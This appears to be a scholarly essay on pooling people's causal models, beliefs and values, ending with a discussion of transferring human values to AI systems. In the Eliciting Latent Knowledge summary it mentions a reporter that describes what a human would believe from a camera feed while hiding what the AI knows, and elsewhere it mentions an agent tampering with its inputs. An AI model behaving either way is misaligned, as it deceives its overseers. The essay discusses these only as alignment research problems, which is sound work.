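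Both studies concern fisheries and have several authors in common, so a replication by another team in another field would be very valuable. A more recent study, *Stakeholder diversity matters* (Jones, Santos and colleagues, 2025), measured how well a small sample of a diverse crowd reproduces a large one. In it, 210 anglers and guides in South Florida rated the quality of bonefish fishing in various years since 1975. The average rating from 66 randomly chosen people was within about 3 per cent of the whole crowd's, and the average from 20 people was within about 7 per cent. These results help in deciding how many people to interview, but the participants drew no causal maps, so the study doesn't show how well pooled maps perform.

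Research on other kinds of group problem-solving gives less reason to expect a benefit from diversity. In *Diversity discovers better problems, not just better solutions* (NOMIS Foundation, 2021), the philosopher Ophelia Deroy reports that researchers have struggled to show that diverse groups reliably find better solutions. In the simulations in *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024), differences in skill slowed groups down on simple problems and had no consistent effect on complex ones.

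### How far people's maps differ

If people in the same occupation made the same mistakes, occupation would help in deciding whom to include. Aminpour, Schwermer and Gray (2021) tested part of this idea in *Do social identity and cognitive diversity correlate in environmental stakeholders?* They interviewed 33 people involved with cod in the western Baltic, including fishers, tourism representatives, campaigners, managers and scientists. Participants chose the concepts in their own maps. The researchers then measured the distance between each pair of maps, based on their shared arrows and the similarity of their overall structures.

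In all five groups, members' maps were on average closer to each other than to outsiders' maps. The difference was statistically significant for the campaigners, tourism representatives and scientists, but not for the fishers or managers. One test on the whole sample gave a p-value of 0.04. Even that probably overstates the evidence, because the tests treat the 528 pairs of people as independent, although each of the 33 people appears in 32 pairs.

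The researchers also simulated 100 samples with different mixtures of occupations. The more varied samples had more varied maps, with a correlation of 0.74. However, they generated each artificial person's map from the maps of one real group, so the simulation mostly reproduces the differences already found among the 33.

In a contrary result from 2017, Stier and others found that experts' maps of a marine food web differed regardless of the type of expertise. Aminpour and colleagues suspect that giving people a fixed list of concepts hid real differences. If so, the pike study, which also used a standard list, may have understated how much its participants disagreed. The cod study didn't test accuracy, so it can't show whether the differences it found would improve a pooled map.

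### When errors cancel

The classic argument for pooling is Condorcet's. Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right about an arrow, and their errors are independent. A majority vote among 11 people is then right 75 per cent of the time, and one among 101 people about 98 per cent. But if each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, because the true cause is hard to see or textbooks give the wrong one, a larger group makes the common misconception look more certain, and the vote is right only 25 per cent of the time with 11 people and 2 per cent with 101.

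Copied beliefs weaken the argument even if people are right on average. Suppose n people estimate the strength of an arrow, each with the same typical error σ, and any two people's errors have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. With a correlation of 0.25, the average of 218 people is about as accurate as the average of four people with independent errors. Adding a few people who learned about pike in some other way would improve accuracy more than adding another hundred anglers from the same clubs.

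Averaging can also produce a map that nobody agrees with. If half a club thinks that stocking a lake strongly increases wild pike (+0.8) and the other half thinks it strongly reduces them (−0.8), the average is zero, and so is the median. The pooled map implies that stocking makes no difference, which every member denies.

An averaged map can also behave differently from every map that went into it. Adigun and colleagues randomly altered a 13-variable map of stroke risk to create maps for seven artificial experts. Depending on the starting conditions, each map settles into a steady state or a repeating cycle. The equally weighted average of the seven has two steady states and two cycles, a combination that none of the individual maps has.

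Adigun and colleagues propose giving more weight to experts whose predictions are further from the pool's, arguing that they contribute more new information. In one example, an expert who starts with half the total weight ends up with between 8 and 13 per cent, depending on the question. The method protects a specialist whose view would have little influence in an ordinary average, but it also gives more weight to someone who is merely confused, because a prediction can be far from the pool's whether it is right or wrong.

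### Pooling algorithms when the true graph is known

Causal discovery algorithms often disagree about the same data, and three papers from 2026 combine their graphs:

- Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, let the algorithms vote and ask an expert about disputed links.
- Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, give more weight to graphs that better predict data held back from the fitting.
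- Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Ensemble Agent*, average the algorithms' support for each link and ask a language model which algorithms to trust in close cases.

| | How the result stays acyclic | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tench and Demeester | Add the best-supported links first and skip any direction that closes a loop | Seven networks with 8 to 109 variables |
| Wu and colleagues | Keep only arrows above a threshold of weighted support | Simulated graphs and a protein-signalling data set |
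| Li and colleagues | Check for loops after adding arrows and undo any step that creates one | Eight synthetic and real benchmarks |

Tench and Demeester pool eight algorithms by first deciding whether two variables are directly linked, and then which way the link points. A panel of people could do the same. If five of ten experts think poor harvests cause conflict and the other five think conflict causes poor harvests, a majority vote on each arrow rejects both, even though all ten see a direct link. Voting on the link first would preserve that agreement and leave only the direction to settle.

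The comparison of the pooled graph with each algorithm on clean data used F1, a score that combines the share of true arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are true. The pooled graph had a significantly better F1 than the algorithm GES in 27 of 28 settings, each a combination of one network and one sample size. It also had a significantly better F1 than PC-Stable, the hardest algorithm to beat, in 18 of 26 settings. It found more of the true arrows than PC-Stable in all 26, but the share of its reported arrows that were true was significantly higher in only one. This is a reasonable trade for a group that will fill in the probabilities later, since a needless arrow does less harm than a missing one.

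Part of the gain comes from the expert, which Tench and Demeester simulated. This expert knows the true graph and answers correctly at a fixed rate, so the pool includes information that the eight algorithms lack. Tabu-AL is a fairer comparison because it is a single algorithm that can also consult the simulated expert, and the pool beat it in 20 of 24 settings. The pool also beat an earlier averaging method without an expert in 27 of 28 settings. In further tests, the method outperformed pooling without an expert only when the expert's answers were better than chance.

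Li and colleagues report the strongest overall performance across their eight benchmarks. In their method, the language model only scores each algorithm's credibility on a disputed link, from 0 to 10, and never proposes links itself. Suppose three algorithms support a link at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Their equal average is 0.5, exactly the threshold. Scores of 8, 1 and 1 raise the average to 0.78, while scores of 1, 1 and 8 lower it to 0.29. Li and colleagues argue that this limited role reduces the risk that the model is just recalling a well-known benchmark. But the prompt includes the variables' names and shows which algorithms support the link, so a model that has memorised the answer can give higher scores to the algorithms that match it.

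Wu and colleagues report that their method matches or exceeds the best individual algorithm and outperforms standard ways of combining graphs. They also prove that, with equal starting weights, its prediction error exceeds the best candidate's by at most 2 log K/(λN), where K is the number of candidates, N is the number of held-out observations, and λ controls how strongly the weights respond to predictive success. The proof requires a very small λ. With ten standardised variables and coefficients of up to 0.5, λ would have to be below about 0.001, but the experiments use 1, so the theorem does not guarantee the good benchmark results. Wu and colleagues also warn that averaging helps less when the candidates are too similar, just as it does when people in a crowd copy each other's beliefs.

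These experiments are a limited guide to pooling people's models. The algorithms all analyse the same data with the same variables, and their errors come from small samples and statistical assumptions that don't hold. People, however, can mean different things by "famine" and can be persuaded by others. Weighting models by predictive success also needs data, which an agency that relies on its experts' experience usually doesn't have. Finally, benchmarks score the result against a correct graph, which doesn't exist for what a group of people mean by a good harvest or a healthy lake.

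## Combining causal beliefs and values in one decision

A shared causal model predicts what each action would do, but a town council or aid agency also needs values to choose between actions. The usual way to combine the two is expected utility. For each action, the group scores how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. The famine experts could leave values aside because they all wanted less famine, but many groups disagree both about what an action would do and about whether that would be good.

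Suppose a council consults two residents about closing the road through a park. Ann wants more visitors and believes there is a 0.8 probability that the closure would attract them, because people like to walk where there are no cars. Ben wants fewer visitors and believes there is a 0.8 probability that the closure would deter them, because most people drive there. Each scores the outcome they want at +1 and the other at −1, and subtracts 0.1 for longer journeys if the road closes. They would draw the same causal graph, with one arrow from the closure to the number of visitors, but assign different probabilities.

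Ann expects 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5 from closing the road, and so does Ben. Leaving it open is worth 0 to both, so they agree that the council should close it. The council then adds up their values:

| Effect of the closure | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| More visitors | 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| Fewer visitors | −1.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The sum is −0.2 in both rows, so the pooled probability makes no difference. A council that wants the highest total will leave the road open, even though everyone it consulted wants it closed.

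### Why the group ends up copying one person

The Pareto principle holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that under this principle, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities if everyone uses the same probabilities and both the members and the group maximise expected utility.

The council could try unequal weights. Let *a* be Ann's weight and 1 − *a* Ben's, let *p* be the pooled probability of more visitors, and let *c* be the cost to each resident. The closure is then worth

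(2a − 1)(2p − 1) − c

With *a* and *p* both at 0.7 and a cost of 0.1, this comes to 0.06, and the council closes the road. But Ann and Ben would both accept any cost below 0.6. To agree with them at every such cost, the council needs (2*a* − 1)(2*p* − 1) to be at least 0.6. The pooled probability *p* must also stay between 0.2 and 0.8, or the council would turn down some bets on visitor numbers that both residents favour, with prizes they both want. So 2*p* − 1 lies between −0.6 and 0.6. The only possibilities are then *a* = 1 with *p* = 0.8, which copies Ann's values and beliefs, and *a* = 0 with *p* = 0.2, which copies Ben's.

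Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved a general result of this kind in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any beliefs its members all share, and that it never chooses an option when everyone prefers another. The only way to meet these conditions is for the group to always adopt the beliefs of one particular member, a dictator. Merging causal models first and then applying the group's values to the result is separate aggregation in this sense.

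The separation is not the source of the trouble, however. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, drops that assumption and considers a single group with fixed opinions. His premises are:

- The members and the group all satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, so each maximises expected utility with some set of probabilities and utilities.
- Anyone can divide an event into less likely ones as finely as they like.
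- The group satisfies the Pareto principle.
- The members' opinions are independent in a technical sense, which roughly means that nobody's utilities or probabilities are a mixture of other people's.

If the group only has to prefer an option when every member strictly prefers it, the group's probabilities or its utilities must be those of one member. A stronger requirement is that the group must also prefer an option when one member prefers it and nobody objects. No way of combining the members' beliefs and values meets this requirement. A council that copied Ann would violate it whenever Ann was indifferent between two options and Ben preferred one.

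Without the independence condition, a group may be able to respect every preference its members share. If Ann and Ben wanted the same thing, the council could average their probabilities. Its expected utility for any action would then be the average of theirs, so whenever they both preferred one action to another, the council would too. This is why the famine experts can jointly recommend a truce while disagreeing about how conflict causes famine.

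### Agreement for opposite reasons

The theorems leave a choice between the Pareto principle and the group's own rationality. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, written in 1997 and published in 2015) reports that most writers would give up the principle, and offers a reason to do so that doesn't depend on any theorem. In Mongin's example, the people of a poor country with old crafts and gentle farming must decide whether to accept a free bridge to a richer neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that a way of life they consider backward will disappear. The other group wants it because they expect only a little more convenience, with the way of life they value left intact. Mongin calls their agreement spurious because their reasons contradict each other.

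He argues that someone who decides on a group's behalf needs reasons, and that a preference alone is not a reason. If the decision-maker may use only the members' reasons, and those reasons conflict, then the members' agreement supports neither accepting nor refusing the bridge.

Such cases are common in Savage's theory because even a small difference in beliefs produces them. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 0.60 to the closure attracting visitors, Ben gives 0.55, and both agree that a spinner lands on green 87 per cent of the time. Ann would then give "more visitors and green" a probability of 0.52, and Ben would give it 0.48. If they want opposite things, both will welcome a scheme that grants Ann's wish if that event happens and Ben's if it doesn't.

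Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, make the same point with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen each score winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5. Both want to fight because each is at least 85 per cent sure of winning. Gilboa and his colleagues argue that society can't justify the duel by pointing to the two men's agreement, though they don't claim that society should stop it.

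They restrict the Pareto principle to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. This restricted condition holds if and only if the group's utility is a linear combination of the members' utilities and its probabilities are a linear combination of theirs. The result about probabilities is surprising, since the condition covers only probabilities that everyone agrees on. To see why it follows, suppose everyone gives an event a probability of one half. They are then all indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't. The group must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event one half. Since events can be divided very finely, this is enough to fix the group's probabilities for everything else. The theorem doesn't specify the weights, so it allows non-dictatorial groups but doesn't guarantee them.

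### The case for respecting every agreement

Defenders of the full Pareto principle can ask what right the council has to overrule Ann and Ben. Neither has complained about the closure or wants to maximise the sum of their scores. Mongin describes a democratic version of this objection, in which political decisions are legitimate only if they originate with the people, so whatever citizens decide unanimously should go ahead. Under consumer sovereignty, a similar doctrine in economics, planners should accept people's preferences as they are.

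Mongin replies that these doctrines support different principles. Democratic sovereignty is about who decides, so the unanimous election of a president is legitimate even if some voters dislike the winner and voted tactically. The Pareto principle is about what an observer should judge to be better. This distinction removes much of the conflict in the park example. The council can close the road because the residents asked it to, even though its own analysis still shows that the closure will do them more harm than good in total.

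Another defence is that nobody can tell which agreements are spurious. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, explains that choices alone don't reveal beliefs if the importance of an outcome may depend on the state of the world. Suppose Ann really thinks the closure is equally likely to attract or deter visitors, but everything at stake matters 1.6 times as much to her if it attracts them and 0.4 times as much if it deters them. She would make the same choices as before, because 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If Ben is her mirror image, they have the same beliefs, and their values sum to +1 whether the closure attracts or deters visitors. So an observer who sees only their choices can't tell whether the closure is worth −0.2 or +1. Dietrich cites Yves Sprumont as defending this behaviourist position.

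This is a good argument against inferring people's beliefs from their choices, but it is weaker when people have drawn and explained their causal models. Ann talked about walkers and Ben about drivers. Unless they are both mistaken about their own opinions, they disagree about what the closure would do.

The strongest reply to the full principle is that Ann and Ben both accept that one of them will be disappointed and both will bear the cost. Their agreement works like a bet that each expects to win at the other's expense. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, accept trade between people with different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but they point out that if people trade because their beliefs are incompatible, at least one of them may be mistaken. They therefore count a unanimous preference only if a single set of beliefs could justify it for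 everyone. The park fails this test, since Ann gains only if the probability of more visitors is above 0.55 and Ben only if it is below 0.45. Mongin's bridge may pass, because if everyone thought a foreign influx unlikely but possible, the modernisers could still hope to gain from a free bridge, and the traditionalists might think the convenience worth the risk.

Mongin also finds spurious unanimity where nobody is uncertain. In a second version of the story, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first effect and the other only the second, but each will accept both effects to get the one it wants. This extension is less convincing, because both groups will prefer the result to having no bridge, and neither will later find out that it was wrong. Ruling out such agreements would rule out most political compromises.

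### Shared beliefs with conflicting sources

The restricted condition assumes that a shared probability is safe to rely on, but Mongin gives an example in which it isn't. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew white will say 0.1, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white, and someone who drew black will say 0.9. If both say 0.1, both must have drawn white, so the number is certainly even, yet a group that accepted their shared figure of 0.1 would bet heavily against it.

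Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call this problem "complementary ignorance" in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. If the two people hear each other's answers before the observer pools them, they will correct themselves. Discussion can help a panel, but it can also spread mistakes.

A shared probability can also rest on contradictory beliefs. Two experts in an earlier example both put the chance of drought and conflict occurring together at 0.24, although one thought drought likely and conflict unlikely, and the other thought the reverse. If they then agree about an insurance policy against both occurring together, Dietrich would call their agreement indirectly spurious. In his own example, all members of a group expect Brexit to harm the British economy. Some believe that government advisers predicted harm and were right, while others believe that the advisers denied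 it and were wrong.

The restricted condition forces the group to keep the 0.24 and, more generally, to average its members' probabilities for complete states, which is linear pooling. Someone building a causal model who adopts the condition to avoid spurious agreement about actions therefore ends up with a spurious correlation between drought and conflict in the pooled model.

Dietrich's remedy is to apply the Pareto principle only when everyone has the same probabilities for everything, which leaves open how to pool beliefs that differ. Pivato and Tchouante separate pooling values from pooling beliefs more completely. They treat choosing the group's utilities as an ethical problem and choosing its probabilities as an epistemic one, and see no reason why one theorem should solve both. Their first condition uses gambles to which even people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same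 odds. Ann and Ben disagree about how many people will visit the park, but each would give about one chance in ten to next year's total ending in a 7. If the group respects unanimous preferences over gambles that come closer and closer to this kind of agreement, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, but the condition does not constrain its beliefs. An agency could then take its beliefs from a model built in two stages, first the arrows and then the probabilities.

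The second condition covers options with only two possible outcomes, where everyone agrees which outcome is better. For people with ordinary probabilities, it again leads to weighted averaging of beliefs. An agency that wants to preserve agreed independencies should therefore accept the first condition without the second.

### People who are unsure of their own probabilities

Ann might not have an exact figure in mind. Suppose she puts the probability of more visitors between 0.5 and 0.8, and Ben puts it between 0.2 and 0.5. Each prefers an option only if it is better at every probability in their range. At 0.5 the closure is worth −0.1 to each of them, so neither prefers it and the spurious agreement disappears. In general, if everyone's ranges share a value, any preference they all hold must hold at that value, so a group that uses that value can respect every shared preference.

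Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon proved in 2016 that this overlap is also necessary. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) models people who find some probabilities more plausible than others and give the less plausible ones less weight when comparing options. The group can then give weight to everyone only if they all consider the same probability distribution most plausible. Even a small difference rules this out. If Ann's most plausible figure is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49, the group must ignore one of them, however similar their other opinions are.

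Allowing people to be unsure also raises the question of how to treat the judgments they withhold. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2025) study the principle that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, the group shouldn't either. They show that this principle leads to dictatorship over values even when everyone has the same range of probabilities, unless that range is a single point.

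In their example, two politicians compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. The reform is worth 30 to the first politician in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and the reverse to the second. Both believe the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8. Neither can call the status quo at least as good as the reform, but their reasons are opposite. The reform is worth +10 to the first politician if the probability is 0.8, and +10 to the second if it is 0.2. Yet the reform's average value to the two politicians is −20 in both states, which is worse than the status quo.

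Kurata and Nakamura therefore apply their principle only where people agree about which outcomes are better. The group's range of probabilities must then reflect enough of its members' uncertainty. Suppose both politicians would get 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so the reform is worthwhile only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. One politician puts that probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the other puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither would endorse the reform, because both ranges include figures below 0.7. A group that used only the figure 0.8 would endorse it, so the group's range must also include a figure between 0.3 and 0.6.

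### New evidence and sure loss

If a group receives evidence between decisions, its way of pooling beliefs must also give sensible results as those beliefs change. The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation, which removes the states that the evidence excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The company board that Russell and colleagues describe was sure to lose money on its two factory bets because its beliefs didn't change by this rule. Any group that breaks the rule can be offered a similar series of bets that is sure to lose it money.

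The requirement rules out most ways of pooling. Dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies it while also basing the group's probability for each event solely on the members' probabilities for that event. Russell and colleagues examine two kinds of rule that satisfy the requirement.

A fixed-prior rule starts with one set of probabilities and updates them only on what the members are certain of. The group therefore ignores any opinion held with less than certainty. If every member of a panel came to think drought was much more likely, but not certain, the group's probability of drought would stay the same.

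Logarithmic pooling, the rescaled geometric average, also passes the test. It gives each of the board's four combinations of success and failure a probability of 1/4, so the chance that exactly one factory succeeds is 1/2. The first bet now has an expected loss of $1,500, so the board declines it. The board is safe only because it overrules its members, who all put the chance of exactly one success at 5/9 and wanted to accept. The result also depends on how finely the board divides the possibilities, since pooling only the question of whether exactly one factory will succeed would have given 5/9. Russell and colleagues prove that if a rule must also treat all states alike and avoid sudden jumps, only weighted geometric averages qualify.

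The dependence on detail is a drawback for causal models. In an earlier example, logarithmic pooling lowered an agreed 50 per cent chance of drought to 44 per cent because the experts disagreed about famine. If they had left famine out of the model, the figure would have stayed at 50 per cent. Linear pooling doesn't have this problem, as long as adding a variable doesn't change each expert's own probabilities for the existing variables.

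*A Theory Of Bayesian Groups* (Dietrich, 2016) extends the test to evidence that only one member has seen. The person offering the bets needs to know only that evidence, and could belong to the group. Averaging fails this test too, while logarithmic pooling passes if every member has some weight. But the pooled model must then adopt any one member's certainty. If one adviser is wrongly certain that road closures never attract visitors, the others cannot correct the pooled model, however strongly they disagree.

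In the 2021 paper, Dietrich adds values and returns to the duel. This time the second gentleman doesn't mind dying and scores it at 0. There are three possibilities: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives these probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. They then learn that there is no better weapon. A pair that averages both values and probabilities gets different advice depending on the order:

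| Method | Value of a duel to the pair |
|---|---|
| Each man updates, then they average | −0.19 |
| They average, then update | +0.08 |
| Logarithmic pooling, in either order | +0.01 |

Few real groups will face a stockbroker who exploits them, but a group whose advice depends on when it meets can't carry out a plan. Dietrich proves that a group must combine values linearly and beliefs logarithmically if it is to update consistently, change its preferences smoothly and satisfy his weak Pareto condition. He conjectures that adding the stronger restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues would leave only groups that take their beliefs from one member, because that condition requires linear pooling.

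The simplest way to stay consistent is to pool once and then update the shared model. Russell and colleagues note that the prior in a fixed-prior rule can be an average of the members' original opinions. It could also come from a two-stage causal model. The board's members all consider the two factories independent, so pooling each factory's chances separately gives 1/2 and 1/2, and multiplying gives 1/4 for each combination. The board would decline the first bet, as it would under logarithmic pooling. After the anvils failed, it would still give the balloons 1/2, because the shared model treats the factories as independent, as the members do. But the group stays consistent only while it keeps to this model. Members who change their minds for reasons other than the recorded evidence no longer have any influence, and a council that polls its experts afresh every year can become inconsistent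 again.

### Where the causal model stops

With equal weights, the closure is worth −0.2 at every probability, so none of these ways of pooling beliefs changes the conclusion about the park. The conclusion does depend on the assumption that Ann and Ben value the number of visitors for its own sake.

Economists of the ex post school, including Peter Hammond, would apply the Pareto principle only to outcomes, after the uncertainty is resolved, and let the decision-maker, whether a council or an AI system, supply the probabilities. Mongin reports an objection he finds powerful, that the outcomes in a model are never final. Each has uncertain consequences of its own, so people's preferences over outcomes also depend on their beliefs about those consequences.

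Suppose Ann wants more visitors because she thinks they would save the park's café and wouldn't bother the birds. Ben wants fewer because he thinks they would drive the birds away and the café would survive without them. Both want to keep the café and the birds, and value them equally. If the council's graph stops at visitors, Ann and Ben have opposite values, and the closure is worth −0.2. If the council adds the café and the birds to the graph, they have the same values and disagree only about causes. The council can then average their predictions of how the closure would affect the café and the birds. Each still expects the closure to be worth 0.5, so the average is 0.5, and the council should close the road.

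## Whether there is one human world model to transfer values from

A council can ask Ann and Ben what they hope would come from having more or fewer visitors, and extend its graph until it includes what they care about. An AI system that acts for many people has to relate their values to a model of the world that none of them has. Research on value transfer usually starts from "the human's world model", or a similar phrase. But Ann and Ben have different causal models, so it isn't clear which one the phrase means.

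### One programmer, one agent, one human

De Blanc's paper on ontological crises starts with a single programmer, who lists the possible states of the agent's model and gives each one a utility. When the agent changes models, it needs a map φ from the new states to the old ones. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model simulate the other. If the agent moves left, for example, predicting the result in the new model should give the same answer as translating into the old model, predicting there and translating back. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. The method adds up the mismatches and searches for the maps with the smallest total.

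In the corridor example, both ends translate with near certainty, but the middle of the five positions corresponds to each of the old model's two inner positions with a probability of about one half. So if the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right end, it would give that position a utility of 1 in the longer corridor and the middle about 0.5. De Blanc expects a practical agent might spread its probability over many models. The agent would translate its utility function into each of these, but the programmer still writes that function for a single model.

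John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) represents a human as a single agent with a single causal DAG. The agent's values concern latent variables, such as other people's happiness. This creates a dilemma for an AI system meant to help. If it uses the human's model, its predictions may be wrong. If it uses a better model, the variables the human cares about may have no meaning there, as when someone values the happiness of ghosts. With several people, the system faces this dilemma once for each person, and ghosts may exist in one person's model but not in another's.

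Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond with plans too complicated for people to follow. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, the camera may still show a diamond. The goal is to train a "reporter" that tells people what the system knows. In their test case, the system predicts the future with a Bayesian network, and the people who label the training data also reason with one. An honest reporter works out each variable in the human network from the system's variables, for instance by finding the diamond's location from what occupies each point in space. A bad reporter instead works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

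The report, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), begins with several humans who label data but soon refers to "the human's Bayes net". ARC's announcement likewise described the report as being about the map between an AI's model and "a human's model". Referring to a single human model is harmless when the question is whether the diamond is in the room, because two people with very different theories of how thieves work will still agree on the answer. It would matter more if the question were whether the police had provoked a riot.

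### Theories with more than one human

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes earlier theories of alignment as special cases with two agents. Its framework allows any number of humans and AI systems, each with their own starting probabilities. Nayebi notes that even two humans are unlikely to start with the same probabilities. The agents take turns announcing their current estimates of how well a task will turn out. After each announcement, the others rule out every state in which they would have heard something different. The agents agree on a task once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

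For N agents, M tasks and at most D states per task, Nayebi proves that fully rational agents need at most a constant multiple of this many messages:

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Going from two agents to ten multiplies the second term by 5⁷, or 78,125. The first term is large too, since a task with 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million states.

Nayebi's agents can have different probabilities, but they share a set of states and a function for scoring those states, so they are all estimating the same quantity. Ann and Ben couldn't use this method to agree on the park, because they score the same outcome in opposite ways. Agents can also agree on an estimate without agreeing on causes. For example, the famine experts could give the same risk of famine for different reasons.

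Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, allows that people may differ even in what they are trying to estimate. In the same public controversy, one person may see a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and a third an economic opportunity. Takahashi therefore rejects the expectation that anyone who reasons well from the same information will reach roughly the same conclusion, and argues that AI systems should instead translate between people's models and report what each translation loses.

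Other recent work allows for differences in people's values. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes the alignment task as navigating the overlapping and conflicting values of many principals, the people or organisations on whose behalf a system acts. People's values could conflict even if they shared every causal belief, so allowing for different values doesn't by itself account for differences in their causal models.

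### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could use the results on aggregation to argue that there is no such thing as the human world model:

1. People's values are about variables in their own causal models.
2. To transfer values, an AI system needs a source model and a map between it and the system's own model.
3. People's causal models differ.
4. A single source model must be either one person's model or an aggregate of several.
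5. No aggregate keeps everything that people share.

Therefore, no single source model represents everyone.

Much of what people value fits premise 1. They care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet, and their idea of a stranger's happiness comes from their model of the world. De Blanc considers defining an agent's goals over its raw inputs instead, since these inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. If human values worked this way, people with different causal models would at least value the same kind of thing. But de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because an agent's builders care about its effects on the world, and the agent might tamper with its inputs. Premise 1 doesn't hold for everything people value, though, since someone can want a headache to stop without having a theory of headaches.

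A system might try to get around premise 2 by asking people to rank its possible actions. *The Pointers Problem* argues that this works only if people can predict what the actions would do, have accurate models, and can fit the actions into those models. A premodern thinker's model, for example, might have had no place for genetic engineering. The ranking therefore still depends on people's causal models, but nobody can examine them. A system that only imitates people is an exception, though it would inherit human failings, including those of groups.

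Premise 3 is true, as the maps of pike, cod and lung disease showed. Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that people also have much in common. People can communicate through language, which suggests that they have similar concepts, and neural networks seem to contain many concepts that humans recognise. This is better evidence for shared variables than for shared arrows. Experts J, K and L all knew what the others meant by "famine", but their votes still produced a loop.

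The argument's main weakness is that premises 4 and 5 need different meanings of "aggregate". Premise 4 is true only if an aggregate can be anything built from people's models, including a list of the models with a probability for each. Premise 5 relies on theorems about rules that return a single probability distribution or a single acyclic graph. Those theorems also assume axioms that a group can reject, such as judging each arrow separately and treating yes and no alike. If people agree on the order of events in time, they can vote on arrows without creating a loop. If their models are compatible in the sense of Alrajeh and colleagues, the merged model keeps everything in them.

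The theorems therefore support only a weaker version of premise 5, that no rule satisfying their axioms can always keep what people share. How much a source model must keep to represent people well enough is also unclear. Averaging two experts' probabilities gave drought and conflict a correlation that neither expert believed in, but the pooled chance of both was off by less than one percentage point, and an agency might well choose the same policy anyway. The sceptic is right that "the human world model" doesn't pick out a model until someone chooses a way to build it, but this doesn't show that the values of many people can't be transferred.

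### Using only the shared part

A cautious system could transfer only values about variables that everyone has and understands in the same way. Christiano and colleagues give a good reason to think this would be enough. They want their reporter to answer only questions that people already understand and that have a clear answer. A system that could do this could keep people safe and leave them room to become wiser, so their future selves could settle the harder questions. If it ever became unclear whether people were alive and healthy, something would already have gone wrong. The conditions for natural latents could help identify the concepts that are safe to use.

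However, keeping people safe often means taking a side on disputed causal claims. Two people may mean the same thing by "a healthy child" but disagree about whether a vaccine makes children healthier. The system has to either offer the vaccine or not, and the shared part of their models isn't enough to decide. The system could also mistake a missing arrow for a claim that there is no effect, which is how the unanimity rule for arrows made a truce look useless. It would have to treat a missing arrow as an open question and find another way to answer it.

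### A probability for every model

The system could keep everyone's models and give each a probability instead of merging them. Each model would keep its own arrows and independencies. The system could work out the effect of an action in each model and then average the results, which is safer than averaging the models first. D'Acunto and colleagues use mixtures of this kind and point out that an ordinary structural causal model can't represent them. Under this approach, the source doesn't have to be a single model, contrary to the sceptic's assumption.

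But the probabilities measure how likely each model is to be true, not how much its owner's wishes should count. Suppose the system starts with a probability of 0.5 for Ann's model and 0.5 for Ben's. It then finds records of visits to other parks that are nine times as likely under Ben's model as under Ann's, so the probability of Ann's model falls to 0.1. If the system defines her values only within her model and multiplies them by its probability, her wishes for the park now count for a tenth of the total instead of half, because she was wrong about how people travel to parks.

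An advanced system would probably conclude that everyone's model is wrong in some way. If it gave nearly all its probability to its own model and weighted people's values by the probabilities of their models, nobody's values would count for much. The system can avoid this by setting the weights on values separately, but it still needs a way to apply each person's values in models other than their own.

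### Translating each person's values separately

The system could do this by translating each person's values into its own model and then combining the translated values. It would not have to merge Ann's causal model with Ben's, and it could apply existing methods for a single human to one person at a time.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a kind of translation that would make this simple. A person's ontology, λ, describes what can happen in terms of the features that the person thinks in. A richer ontology, λ̂, has a linear translation Ψ to the person's if applying Ψ to the richer description always gives the person's own:

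Ψ(λ̂(ξ)) = λ(ξ) for every ξ that can happen

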